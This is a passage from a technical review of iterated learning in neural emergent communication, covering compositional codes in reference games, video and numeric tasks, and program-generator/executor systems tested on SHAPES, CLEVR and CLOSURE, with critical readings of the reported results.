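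6. *Number of pairs.* Withhold pairs only after the chain works with all of them, or if there are too many to label. The sample is too small if successive speakers keep disagreeing about the code. It may be too large if they agree almost perfectly on a code that is still irregular. In an autoencoder model, a falling number of distinct messages points to too little reconstruction instead.
7. *Number of generations.* Record each new learner's error after the same number of training steps. Bunyan and colleagues found that errors fell faster in later generations, as the code became easier to learn. If this doesn't happen, the chain isn't favouring simpler codes and more generations are unlikely to help. If it happens while the number of distinct messages shrinks, the code is becoming degenerate, and the task needs to punish ambiguity more strongly.

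## Inputs, meanings and group sizes for which the loop works or fails

Iterated learning can fail to produce a compositional code even with good settings. Researchers have run similar procedures on counted objects, pictures, directions for moving around a grid and videos of bouncing balls, with results ranging from almost perfect codes to complete collapse. Most of these experiments changed several things at once, so deciding what caused a failure is often a matter of judgement.

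### The same numbers in three formats

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, presented the same meanings to networks in three ways. Each meaning was a collection of up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B. The speaker described it with at most two symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the listener had to find it among 15 candidates. The formats were:

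- *Concatenation.* Two lists of zeros and ones, joined together, state the number of As and the number of Bs.
- *Image.* A picture shows the objects.
- *Bag.* The network receives one vector per object, in no particular order, and has to work out the numbers itself.

Pairs of networks that were never replaced didn't develop a compositional code with any input format. In the chains, topographic similarity kept rising with concatenated inputs and images, but no compositional code appeared with bags.

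Guo and colleagues ran each condition only once, although they say the codes varied little in earlier trial runs. Each format also needed its own type of encoder, so the encoder may have caused some of the difference.

To explain the result, Guo and colleagues taught new networks three codes, with ten runs for each: a hand-written compositional code, a shuffled version of it, and a code from a pair of networks that had only played the game. With concatenated inputs and images, new listeners learned the compositional code fastest. With bags, they learned the networks' own code fastest, even though new speakers still found the compositional code easier. Guo and colleagues conclude that the loop works only if the compositional code is the easiest one for listeners. Three formats are too few to establish this, but the test takes little enough compute to run before building a chain.

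*Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (Guo, 2019), a master's thesis from the same project, describes a game in which the listener had to rebuild a bag of objects from the message. For bags with five Bs and zero to five As, one pair of networks used the messages *tthh*, *thhh*, *thww*, *hhwh*, *hwww* and *wwww*. No letter stands for "five Bs", but the messages change gradually as the number of As grows.

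The usual topographic similarity score doesn't capture this pattern because, by its measure of distance, five is as far from four as it is from one. On that score, the networks' code from this game got 0.32 and a perfectly compositional code got 1. When Guo used the numerical distance between meanings instead, the networks' code got 0.60 and the compositional code got 0.38.

Iterated learning then raised the second score by about 0.1, so the loop did have an effect with bags, but it seems to have strengthened the gradual pattern that was easy for these networks rather than the one the researchers wanted. This fits the prediction that a chain amplifies its learners' biases. The gradual codes were also useful, since new listeners could interpret messages about collections they had never seen.

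When Guo switched to concatenated inputs, with up to eight objects of each type, the chain produced a code in which the first letter gave the number of As and the second the number of Bs. Only three of the 80 messages broke this pattern, and each duplicated another message. For example, *sv* meant both "three As and five Bs" and "three As and six Bs".

Concatenated inputs make the task easier because they already separate the attributes. Success with them shows that the loop can carry this separation into the messages, but not that it can find the attributes in unseparated input. Ren and colleagues' experiments also used such inputs, so results with raw data will probably be weaker.

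### Networks in place of grammars

Kirby's grammar-based agents developed codes with clearly visible beginnings and endings. Perkins first tried to reproduce this by simply replacing the grammar with recurrent networks, but nearly all meanings ended up with the same message. The code scored 0.024 on a scale from 0 (all messages identical) to 1 (all different).

Removing duplicates from the lessons had kept the languages of Kirby's students from collapsing, but here it raised this score only to 0.039 in a world of 1,089 meanings and 0.05 in one of 100,000. Perkins attributes the difference to how the agents learn. A grammar can reproduce its lessons exactly and generalises only through its hand-written merging rules. A network learns the code slightly inexactly each time, and the errors accumulate over the generations.

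Perkins prevented the collapse by adding a listener network and training on reconstruction, as in the autoencoder model. For images, the listener instead had to find a matching picture among five. The table compares agents trained in chains with agents trained without chains, over five runs each. The first two rows come from the world of 1,089 meanings.

| Input | Held-out accuracy, no chain | Held-out accuracy, chain | Topographic similarity, no chain | Topographic similarity, chain |
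|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (messages as probabilities) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Attributes (discrete messages) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Images with one shape | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Images with two shapes | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Images with three shapes | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

All the averages improved, but the gains stopped after two or three generations, and Perkins calls them modest. In the image experiments, a listener that guesses among five pictures is right 20% of the time, so accuracy with three shapes rose only from chance to just above it. The 95% accuracy with one shape doesn't measure generalization to new combinations, because the held-out pictures showed familiar objects in new positions.

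The topographic similarity scores for attributes may look worse than they are. Messages had six letters, drawn from an alphabet of four. Two letters can distinguish only 16 values, so a regular code needs three letters to encode the 33 values of each attribute, and two values of the same attribute may differ in one, two or three letters. If a perfectly regular code assigns these three-letter parts at random, its expected score is only about 0.4. A score of 0.30 is therefore much closer to the practical maximum than it seems.

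The same alphabet allows only 4,096 messages, too few for each meaning in the world of 100,000 to have its own. This shortage may have contributed to the fall in held-out accuracy that Perkins found in that world.

### Starting from a language that is already regular

Other researchers give the first generation a complete language and study how the chain changes it. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, used directions for moving around a grid. One version of their language lists the moves in order, as in "up 2 left 3 down 1". Another also numbers them, as in "m1 up 2 m2 left 3 m3 down 1". A third numbers the moves but lets them appear in any order.

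The second version is redundant because both the order and the markers convey the sequence. Human languages tend to avoid such redundancy. Russian, for instance, has flexible word order and marks the roles of words with case endings, while English has a fairly fixed order and few endings. The experiment tested whether a chain of networks would also drop the redundant version.

When the first lessons mixed the three versions equally, their proportions stayed roughly the same for 20 generations, apart from a growing number of utterances that fitted none of them. Withholding half the data from each new learner barely affected the proportions. In another test, the first language left out each marker 10% of the time, and it became unintelligible before the learners settled on a rule.

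Lian and colleagues also gave teachers a preference for short messages by having them produce several utterances and teach the shortest. Agents that started with the redundant version soon began to leave out whole moves instead of just the markers. New learners still copied their teachers accurately, but listeners could no longer recover the route. When agents started with the mixture, the preference worked well for about five generations as the short version without markers took over, but then the messages became too short to understand.

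These results are weak evidence against the claim that iterated learning favours compositional codes, because all three versions were compositional from the start. The chain only had to choose among them. Its design also favoured stability. Teachers sampled their utterances at random from everything they might say, so pupils received the full mixture. Teaching only the most probable message, as Lu and colleagues did, would have given them a single version for each route. (The proportions also come from a single run of each condition.)

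The other likely cause is that nothing rewarded the agents for being understood. *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) added such a reward. Networks first learned a small language in which a marker followed two-thirds of the objects. In one version, the subject always came before the object, and in the other either could come first. Speakers and listeners then played a game in which the listener had to work out who did what to whom. A trade-off between word order and markers appeared, as in human learners, although some details differed.

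This experiment had no generations, so communication produced the result, not relearning. No one has tested whether the same reward would fix the original chain.

### Common and rare meanings

Some meanings come up far more often than others in real use. De Ponte and colleagues added this to their autoencoder model by making each meaning's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law that also describes word frequencies. The most common meaning then takes up about 27 of a pupil's 320 lessons.

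The code still became expressive, compositional and stable, though it took about 30 generations instead of 20. The most common meanings became regular last, because pupils meet them often enough to memorise an irregular message, as English speakers do with the forms of "to be". A rare meaning usually has to follow the general rule, because most pupils never see its message.

The outcome was very different when De Ponte and colleagues applied the skew to single bits. The most frequent bit was 1 in half of the lessons, the second in a quarter and the third in a sixth, down to about 3% for the last. Stability stayed near zero, while expressivity and compositionality fluctuated around 0.4. The message bits for the first few meaning bits were fairly reliable, but the others kept changing between generations.

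De Ponte and colleagues conclude that frequency helps a language only when it applies to units that learners can take in as wholes. The results also fit the simpler explanation that pupils get few chances to learn how to express a 1 in the later bits, because those bits are almost always 0 in the lessons.

The stability score also exaggerates the failure. It gives equal weight to all 65,536 meanings, which contain eight 1s on average, while the meanings in the lessons contain only about 1.7. Most of the score therefore depends on meanings unlike those the pupil has seen. A score that weighted each meaning by its frequency would measure whether pupils could at least reproduce the messages they were likely to need.

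### Hidden properties in videos

Kaszyński tested whether networks could develop a compositional code for properties that no single picture shows directly. The data were 300 simulated videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing, with five possible values each for the ball's friction and elasticity. A pretrained image network turned the frames into features, and a speaker described each ball with two symbols from a vocabulary of five. The listener then had to identify which of two balls had more friction and which was more elastic.

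The speakers trained with three listeners at once. Kaszyński reset all three listeners every 40 epochs but never reset the speakers. A run counted as compositional if its PosDis was above 0.4.

| Training | Compositional runs | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two speakers, no iterated learning | 20% | 77.7% |
| Two speakers, iterated learning, 200 epochs | 40% | 74.5% |
| Two speakers, iterated learning, 400 epochs | 54% | 77.7% |
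| The same, with four symbols per message | 35% | 87.1% |
| Three speakers, iterated learning | 100% | 98.1% |
| Four speakers, iterated learning | 100% | 98.3% |
| LazImpa, without iterated learning | 0% | 70.3% |

The third accuracy figure needs explaining, because Kaszyński's comparison of training methods prints 79.3% in its place. That is the average for the 43 compositional runs only. The other 37 runs averaged 75.9%, so the average for all 80 is about 77.7%, the same as without iterated learning. (Another table in the paper gives 76.7% for the same condition, which is slightly worse.)

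With two speakers, the loop raised the share of runs with compositional codes from 20% to 54% but did not raise average accuracy on new combinations. Compositional runs were only 3.4 points more accurate than the others, so the larger share should add about 1.2 points to the average. Accuracy varied by five or six points between runs, enough to hide a gain of that size.

It is also unclear whether the resets or the group of three listeners made compositional codes more common. Kaszyński introduced the two together, and reports no runs with three listeners and no resets, or with resets and only one listener.

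When Kaszyński let the image network train along with the speakers, its features predicted elasticity more accurately, but held-out accuracy fell from 78.0% to 67.8% and the number of compositional runs fell from 12 to 8 out of 20. In one run, PosDis reached 0.993 while held-out accuracy was only 33.7%, so the code separated the attributes cleanly but was nearly useless for the task.

#### Why pressure for efficiency didn't help

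*LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) presents a method for shortening messages. It pairs a "lazy" speaker, which is penalized for long messages, with an "impatient" listener, which guesses the input after every symbol. The penalty takes effect only once the two communicate well. Average message length fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.5, and the most common inputs got the shortest messages. The inputs were 1,000 separate items without attributes, so the experiment couldn't test for compositional structure.

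Kaszyński's messages had a fixed length, so the speaker was penalized for varying its symbols rather than for sending longer messages. The listener was "impatient", meaning that it had to judge both properties after each symbol. This probably worked against a compositional code, in which the first symbol reveals only one property, because it rewarded the speaker for encoding both properties in that symbol.

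The table shows that 20% of the runs without iterated learning became compositional, so iterated learning was not necessary in these experiments. Kaszyński writes that it was, citing LazImpa's failure as confirmation.

#### Why categories failed

Kaszyński also tried a game with photographs, in which the listener had to pick, from five candidates, the picture in the same category as the speaker's, such as a type of animal. The networks trained on 80 categories. On 20 new ones they were right 27.5% of the time, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. Simply choosing the picture with the most similar features was right 50.2% of the time.

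The networks probably memorised a code for each category because the game never required anything else. The test also used new categories, which made it harder than the test with videos, where every value of friction and elasticity had appeared in training.

With the same photographs, comparing continuous properties such as brightness and saturation worked better. But the advantage over a single-symbol code was only one percentage point with two properties (75.9% against 74.9%) and five with six properties (40.5% against 35.5%). Separate parts seem to help more when there are more properties to describe.

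### More speakers, more listeners

In the video experiments, all 80 runs with four speakers became compositional, with an average PosDis of 0.999. The speakers divided up each video rather than forming a larger community in the usual sense. Each speaker saw two of the eight frames and sent two symbols, so the listener received eight symbols about each ball instead of two.

Kaszyński attributes the improvement to the division of labour, not the extra symbols, because a single speaker with four symbols per message did worse. But four symbols allow only 625 messages, while the four speakers' eight symbols allow 390,625, so a fair test would give one speaker all eight. In the same control, the extra symbols raised accuracy by about ten points, even though compositional codes became rarer.

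Another control gives Kaszyński's explanation more support. When the four speakers received frames from random points in the video, all 20 runs still became compositional. The speakers therefore didn't need to specialise in consecutive stages, such as the slide or the bounce.

A network that compared the features of the two balls directly, without messages, reached only about 90%, while the four speakers reached 98.3%. Messages can't contain more information than the features they describe, so some of the gain must come from easier or longer training. All the four-speaker runs also used iterated learning, so nobody knows whether its resets still mattered.

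Four speakers did not always succeed either. In a second set of videos, where two balls collided, only 13 of 20 runs with four speakers and a larger image network became compositional. In real footage of falling objects, going from two speakers to four raised the share of compositional runs from 30% to 90%, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8%.

*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) found that as a population of ordinary speakers and listeners grew, compositional structure stayed almost constant and generalisation got worse. It attributes this to the agents being too similar. A review, *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), reports that larger populations developed more structure when the agents learned at different speeds. Adding identical networks is therefore unlikely to help much by itself.

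Large groups can still agree on a code. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues trained populations in which every agent both spoke and listened, and learned from each conversation separately. The agents developed shared words, and the languages they used more consistently were easier to learn. But each message was a single symbol, so the words had no parts to combine.

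### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Many of the remedies in this table come from experiments that also changed other things, so it is best to try them one at a time.

| Symptom | Probable cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More and more meanings share the same message | Nothing penalises ambiguity | Add a reference game or reconstruction. Removing duplicates from the lessons is not enough for networks. |
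| Play is near-perfect, but topographic similarity doesn't rise | The input hides the attributes, so another code is easier to learn | Compare how fast new listeners learn a hand-written compositional code and the networks' own. If theirs is faster, change the input format or the encoder. |
| Topographic similarity is low, but held-out accuracy is high | The code has another kind of structure, or the alphabet limits the score | Score a hand-written code that uses the same alphabet, and try a different distance between meanings. |
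| Competing variants keep their original proportions | Pupils copy the teacher's full mixture | Teach only the most probable message, and reward the speaker for being understood. |
| Pupils copy accurately, but listeners understand less each generation | Messages are losing information, often because of a preference for short ones | Reward successful communication, and penalise length only once accuracy is high. |
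| A few very common meanings stay irregular | Pupils can memorise them | Run more generations, or limit repeats in the lessons. |
| Some attributes are stable and others keep changing | The lessons rarely include some values | Balance the values of each attribute, even if some whole meanings remain more common. |
| Only some runs with the same settings become compositional | The outcome depends on the random starting weights | Train for longer, or divide the input among several speakers. Report the average over all runs. |
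| PosDis rises, but held-out accuracy doesn't | The benefit is too small to detect, or the listener doesn't use the structure | Run more seeds, and test a new listener with the speaker frozen. |
| Accuracy is near chance on new categories | The task rewards a separate label for each category | Ask about properties that many categories share. |

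## Applying the loop to a program generator and an executor

In the experiments so far, messages described objects, numbers or routes. Vani and colleagues used messages with more internal structure, namely short programs for answering questions about pictures. One network writes the program and another runs it. If the programs have reusable parts, the pair should be able to answer new kinds of questions by rearranging familiar instructions.

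### How a program answers a question

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues assembled a different network for each question from a shared set of small networks called modules. One module might find red things, and another might shift attention to the area above them. A standard language parser and a few rules determined which modules to use and how to connect them.

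Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, replaced the parser with a trained network, the program generator. It turns the question into a list of tokens, each naming a module. The executor connects these modules and runs the resulting network on the image. All the modules have the same general-purpose design, so operations don't need specially built ones.

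For the question "Is a green shape left of a square?", the correct program is:

*and color[green] scene transform[left_of] shape[square] scene*

The list needs no brackets because each module takes a fixed number of inputs. *And* takes two, *scene* supplies the image and takes none, and the others take one. The executor can therefore work out the steps:

1. *Shape[square]* marks the squares in the image.
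2. *Transform[left_of]* marks the area to the left of them.
3. *Color[green]* marks the green shapes.
4. *And* keeps whatever steps 2 and 3 have in common, and a final classifier turns the result into "yes" or "no".

### Why tokens need a consistent meaning

A module's name doesn't determine what it computes. As Andreas and colleagues point out, nothing forces the module called *and* to find an overlap. It learns to because it appears in many programs, and finding the overlap helps in all of them.

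This works only if the generator uses each token consistently. Suppose that, for "Is a green shape above a circle?", it uses *color[green]* to find the circle. The module receives the same image features as when it is used to find green things, so it can't mark only circles in one program and only green things in the other. It can mark both in each program, however, and a later module such as *transform[above]* could learn to pick out the circles. The system might then answer every training question correctly, but *transform[above]* would fail on a question about something above a square.

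Even correct programs don't guarantee reusable modules. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) gave two types of executor the correct programs for new combinations of familiar phrases. On one set of questions, modules that passed each other full feature maps were right 44.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for modules that passed only a short vector. A feature map can hold much more detail, which probably makes it easier for modules to depend on each other's quirks.

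### Why joint training seldom finds good programs

Johnson and colleagues explain that training both networks together is difficult because the generator has to write useful programs before the modules do anything useful, while the modules have to learn from programs that may be wrong. They therefore trained the generator on correct programs first. Their questions came from CLEVR, which has about 700,000 computer-written training questions about rendered 3D scenes and a correct program for each. The system answered 88.6% of test questions correctly with 9,000 of these programs, 95.4% with 18,000, and 96.9% with all of them.

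*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether training alone could find the right arrangement of modules. Its questions were about whether one of 36 letters and digits was left of, right of, above or below another. In the hardest version, each character that came first in a question had only one partner in training, and the test used all the other pairs.

When the modules were arranged as a tree, with two modules each looking for one character in the image and a third comparing the results, they made almost no errors on new pairs. In a chain, where each module passes its output to the next, the same modules did barely better than guessing. Two well-known networks that don't use programs fell in between. MAC, which attends to the question and image in repeated steps, had an error rate of 14%, and FiLM, which uses the question to rescale the features of an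 image network, had an error rate of 35%.

Bahdanau and colleagues then had the model learn during training whether to use the tree or the chain. When the tree started with a probability of 10%, its probability ended at 8% or lower, and the error on new pairs was 32% or 48%, depending on the type of module. When it started at 90%, the model converged on the tree and the error was below 0.5%. Harder questions allow a huge number of arrangements, so the right one would typically start with a probability below 10%.

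The reason is probably the same as in the reference game. The reward depends only on the answers to training questions, and a chain can learn those answers too. But more varied questions can help. In another test, the tree was fixed and each module had to learn which words of the question to use. The average error fell from 27% with one partner per character to 3% with two, and nine of the ten runs with two partners were almost perfect.

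True programs aren't always necessary either. *Learning to Reason* (2017) describes a system that found programs from scratch and scored 96.19% on SHAPES, a simple yes-or-no data set created by Andreas and colleagues. But people had designed its modules for particular operations, so *and*, for example, always computed an overlap. On CLEVR, the system scored only 69.0% without example programs, compared with 83.7% when it first imitated programs derived by hand-written rules. Without the examples, it did no better than guessing on questions that compare an attribute of two objects.

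### One generation with programs as messages

Vani and colleagues treat the program generator as the speaker and the executor as the listener. The phases follow Ren and colleagues' procedure, with some true programs added:

1. *Play.* The generator reads a question and samples a program, and the executor uses it to answer from the image. Both networks learn from the result. In each batch of 128 examples, four come with true programs, which the generator also learns to copy.
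2. *Transmission.* The generator writes programs for questions from the training set, and the researchers save the question–program pairs. If a question has a true program, they save that one instead.
3. *Teaching the generator.* A new generator with random weights learns from these pairs for a limited number of steps.
4. *Fitting the executor.* A new executor learns to answer questions using the new generator's programs, while the generator stays fixed.

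In the paper's main text, the programs in step 2 come from the execution engine, which is its name for the executor. This must be a slip, because the executor takes programs as input and can't produce them. The pseudocode correctly samples them from the generator.

In the play phase, the executor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The generator's choices are discrete, so it learns by REINFORCE and follows this gradient:

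E[clip(−L, −5, 5) × ∇log p(z | q)]

Here q is the question, z is the program and L is the executor's loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The reward is clipped to between −5 and 5 so that a single very bad answer can't dominate an update. Since L is never negative, only the lower limit ever applies, and it does so when the correct answer gets a probability below about 0.7%. For a yes-or-no question, giving each answer a probability of 50% yields a reward of −0.69.

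Vani and colleagues label this formula the gradient of a loss, but minimising that loss would make the worst programs more likely. The parameter update therefore has to go in the direction of the formula, not against it.

| Setting | SHAPES questions | CLEVR questions |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Question–program pairs transmitted | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Teaching the generator | 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
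| Fitting the executor | 250 steps | 50 steps (old executor kept) |
| Generator's learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Executor's learning rate | 0.0005 or 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Runs per result | 3 | 8 |

The bottleneck comes from the short teaching phase. Pairs are not scarce, since the SHAPES training set has only 135 different questions and each appears about 1,900 times among the transmitted pairs. In their slides, Vani and colleagues describe the signs of badly chosen phase lengths. A generator taught too briefly writes uncertain, variable programs, while one taught for too long copies the old generator's quirks. If the executor has too little time to adapt, the rewards are noisy when play begins. If it has too much, it overfits to a generator that is still imperfect.

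### Unseen types of question

To test generalisation, Vani and colleagues created SHAPES-SyGeT, a new split of SHAPES into training and test questions. Each image is a three-by-three grid whose cells are empty or contain a red, green or blue circle, square or triangle. The questions follow 12 templates, seven for training and five for testing. Training questions include "Is a red shape above a green shape?" and "Is a circle left of below a square?" A test question might be "Is a red shape left of below a green shape?", which combines the colours of the first training question with the two-part position of the second.

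Vani and colleagues compared two designs for the executor. In Johnson and colleagues' Tensor-NMN, every module has its own weights. In Tensor-FiLM-NMN, which Vani and colleagues designed, all modules share one set of filters, and each module only rescales and shifts the filters' outputs. Tensor-FiLM-NMN also adds up features from left to right and from top to bottom, which makes spatial relations such as "left of" easier to represent.

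The table gives accuracy with and without the loop. The "familiar" columns are for questions that appeared in training, paired with new images.

| Executor and number of true programs | Familiar, no loop | Familiar, loop | Unseen templates, no loop | Unseen templates, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-NMN, 20 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 61.6% | 64.8% |
| Tensor-NMN, 135 | 70.0% | 76.3% | 64.1% | 66.1% |
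| Tensor-FiLM-NMN, 20 | 64.9% | 95.4% | 60.5% | 85.8% |
| Tensor-FiLM-NMN, 135 | 85.1% | 100% | 69.2% | 97.1% |

With the better design, the loop raised accuracy on unseen templates by 25 points with 20 true programs and by 28 points with 135. With Tensor-NMN, it added only about three and two points, respectively. Better programs seem to help little if the executor can't learn modules that work in new arrangements.

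The scores without the loop are close to what guessing would achieve. Andreas and colleagues report that always giving the more common answer scored 63.0% on the original SHAPES test, though the proportion of that answer may differ in the new split. Vani and colleagues report that FiLM and MAC, which use no programs, scored 60.9% and 60.5% on the unseen templates. Every network answered all the training examples correctly.

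The familiar questions help explain this. Vani and colleagues' counts list the same 135 different questions in training and in this test, so only the images are new, although the paper describes the questions as left out of training. Without the loop, the better executor still got only 64.9% of them right with 20 true programs. It had probably memorised the training images, so much of the loop's benefit may come from preventing this, in addition to any improvement in how the programs combine.

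The result with 20 true programs is also uncertain, because its standard deviation is 15 points over only three runs, compared with two points for the result with 135. But the slides report that accuracy with 40 true programs came close to accuracy with 135 when the loop was used, and did not when it wasn't.

### Which parts of the loop mattered

Vani and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time, using the better executor and 20 true programs. One part was spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. This stops small differences in the input from causing large differences in the output, which makes exceptions harder to memorise. They applied it only during the teaching phase, to the part of the generator that writes the program.

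| Version | Familiar questions | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 95.4% | 85.8% |
| No spectral normalisation | 80.3% | 63.0% |
| Old generator kept, with no teaching phase | 83.4% | 66.4% |
| New executor starts from earlier weights | 79.2% | 62.6% |
| Old executor kept | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| No loop | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| No loop, with spectral normalisation | 64.2% | 59.6% |

Every change removed most or all of the gain on unseen templates. In the fourth row, as in seeded iterated learning, the new executor starts from the weights its predecessor had before play. This is useful when the language is worth preserving, but here it may also preserve what the executor memorised about the images. Keeping the old executor altogether gave even worse results. Vani and colleagues observed that a partly trained executor tends to overfit to the images while the generator's programs are still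 unreliable.

The second and third rows show that, without spectral normalisation, a chain that retaught its generator did no better on unseen templates than one that kept the old generator. Early stopping alone was therefore not enough of a bottleneck for the generator. The last row shows that spectral normalisation alone didn't help either, so the gain came from combining the two.

As with the main result, each average in these comparisons comes from only three runs, and the full loop's results varied widely between runs. The differences between the middle rows are too small to rank them.

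Vani and colleagues' generator samples the programs it transmits, so the next generator also learns from less probable ones. They did not test whether choosing the programs differently would change the results. Lu and colleagues got better results in some conditions by transmitting only the most probable message, and the same change would be easy to try here.

### CLEVR and new combinations of phrases

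CLEVR was a harder test because its questions are longer and its images more complex. An executor needs more than a day on one graphics card to reach 95% accuracy, even with true programs. Retraining it in every generation would have taken too long, so Vani and colleagues kept the old executor and reset only the generator. This method failed completely on SHAPES, but CLEVR has far more training data, which makes the images harder to memorise.

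They provided 100 true programs and tested the networks on ordinary CLEVR questions and on CLOSURE, a set of tests Bahdanau and colleagues built from new combinations of CLEVR's phrases. All seven CLOSURE tests involve matching phrases such as "the same size as the red block". In CLEVR, "and" joins two descriptions of position, but one CLOSURE test uses it to join a position with a match, as in "left of the red cylinder and the same size as the red block".

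The table gives accuracy with the standard deviation between runs. Vector-NMN is the design in which modules pass short vectors to each other. The last column, from Bahdanau and colleagues, is for a Vector-NMN system that did not use the loop and whose generator learned from all 700,000 true programs.

| Test | Tensor-NMN, no loop | Tensor-NMN, loop | Vector-NMN, no loop | Vector-NMN, loop | Vector-NMN, all true programs |
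|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLEVR questions | 91.2 ± 7 | 96.4 ± 1 | 96.0 ± 1 | 96.4 ± 0 | – |
| "And" with a match and a position (and_mat_spa) | 27.8 ± 17 | 26.4 ± 16 | 40.0 ± 13 | 33.5 ± 18 | 32.5 ± 17 |
| "Or" with a match (or_mat) | 32.7 ± 11 | 48.1 ± 24 | 36.7 ± 11 | 56.3 ± 23 | 64.9 ± 25 |
| "Or" with a match and a position (or_mat_spa) | 28.6 ± 13 | 40.5 ± 22 | 33.0 ± 11 | 44.4 ± 24 | 47.4 ± 23 |
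| Comparison with a match (compare_mat) | 79.3 ± 11 | 85.1 ± 17 | 66.0 ± 11 | 87.3 ± 12 | 95.3 ± 6 |
| Comparison with a match and a position (compare_mat_spa) | 74.6 ± 13 | 85.3 ± 13 | 67.7 ± 14 | 87.1 ± 14 | 94.4 ± 6 |
| Position inside a match (embed_spa_mat) | 82.4 ± 7 | 94.7 ± 3 | 86.3 ± 7 | 90.0 ± 8 | 97.2 ± 4 |
| Match inside a position (embed_mat_spa) | 73.9 ± 14 | 94.1 ± 2 | 89.4 ± 3 | 93.6 ± 3 | 97.3 ± 2 |

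Averaged over the seven CLOSURE tests, the loop raised accuracy from 57% to 68% with Tensor-NMN and from 60% to 70% with Vector-NMN. The system with all 700,000 true programs averaged 76%, so the loop closed about two-thirds of the gap for Vector-NMN.

The individual gains are less certain because the runs varied widely. If we treat the eight runs as independent, only five of the 14 CLOSURE differences are larger than 2.5 standard errors. All five are gains for the loop, and none involves "and" or "or".

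Accuracy on and_mat_spa fell for both designs, but by much less than the variation between runs. This test is difficult for any system that has to write its own programs. Even when training included all the true programs, accuracy with the generator's programs was only 32.5%, whereas the executor reached 86.3% when given the correct program for each test question. The loop can't be expected to fix this failure, because the old generator has no correct programs of this type to pass on.

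Further training doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. When Bahdanau and colleagues gave the trained system 36 new questions of this type with answers but no programs, accuracy reached only 40.8%. The generator assigned the correct programs such low probability that it never sampled them, so it was never rewarded for them. When the correct programs were added, accuracy rose to 87.8%.

Accuracy on the ordinary CLEVR questions is little evidence of the loop's effect, because Vector-NMN reached 96.0% with 100 true programs and no loop. Vani and colleagues emphasise that 100 true programs gave results comparable to those of earlier systems that used 1,000 or 18,000, but most of that reduction must come from the architecture and from training on true programs throughout play. The loop did improve the CLOSURE results, and it made the generated programs match the true ones much more often.

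### Relearning, or more practice with true programs?

In the loop, the generator relearns the previous generator's programs and also gets more practice with the true ones. The control is the version without the loop, which amounts to one long phase of play. It uses the same architecture and practises the same true programs in every batch, so access to true programs alone can't explain the loop's better results. But the control gets less of this practice, and it never resets either network.

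On SHAPES, the loop gives a generator many more examples with true programs. The 20 true programs cover 15% of the 135 training questions, as Vani and colleagues note in their slides. If the transmitted questions are a random sample, about 38,000 of the 256,000 pairs contain a true program. Play adds another 8,000 examples, so a generator trains on roughly 46,000 in 4,000 steps. Without the loop, it would train on 16,000 in the same number of steps.

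With 135 true programs, every training question has one, so every transmitted program is a true one and none comes from the old generator. The rise from 69.2% to 97.1% is the most reliable result in the SHAPES experiments, but relearning an inherited code can't explain it. The cause must be the resets, the concentrated training on true programs, spectral normalisation or some mixture of these.

In CLEVR, by contrast, only 100 of the 699,989 training questions have true programs, so a random sample of 256,000 pairs would contain about 37 of them. Because the teaching phase contains almost no true programs, the generator practises them less often over a whole generation than it would without the loop. The gains on CLOSURE are smaller than those on SHAPES, but they are better evidence that relearning improves programs, because extra practice with true programs can't explain them.

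Two further controls would settle most of the question for SHAPES. The first would train each new generator in the chain only on the true programs, discarding the programs from the old generator. The second would remove the loop but train on true programs as often as the chain does. If both fell well short of the full loop with 20 true programs, relearning would explain the full loop's advantage.

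### Photographs

Vani and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments on GQA, a large set of questions about photographs. Its programs draw on thousands of possible arguments, such as "skirt" and "player", so training a generator from scratch in every generation would have taken too long. They kept what the networks had learned about individual words and program tokens, and reset the rest.

| Training | Accuracy |
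|---|---|
| 4,000 true programs, no loop | 45.5% |
| The same, with partial resets of the executor only | 46.9% |
| The same, with the full loop | 48.0% |
| All 943,000 true programs, no loop | 48.6% |
| True programs given in training and at test time | 55.6% |

Unlike the others, this experiment includes a control that resets only the executor, with no relearning by the generator, and this alone produced more than half of the gain. The full loop added 1.1 points, a small but fairly consistent improvement across three runs. With only 0.4% of the true programs, the full loop came close to the result with all of them, but so did the version without the loop, which was only about three points behind.

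Vani and colleagues did not get a compositional program language in any of these experiments without using some true programs. They considered that infeasible at the time because the generator and executor are hard to train together. The loop therefore extended a language that people had partly specified, unlike in the reference games, where the networks had to invent their own.

### Work since 2021

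Later researchers have borrowed parts of this approach more often than the whole procedure. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) describes a related method, in which a network that writes programs from examples of inputs and outputs is retrained on its own programs. One round raised accuracy on new inputs by more than three percentage points, and many of the programs became shorter than the originals. This fits the idea that relearning favours simple codes, but further rounds added little.

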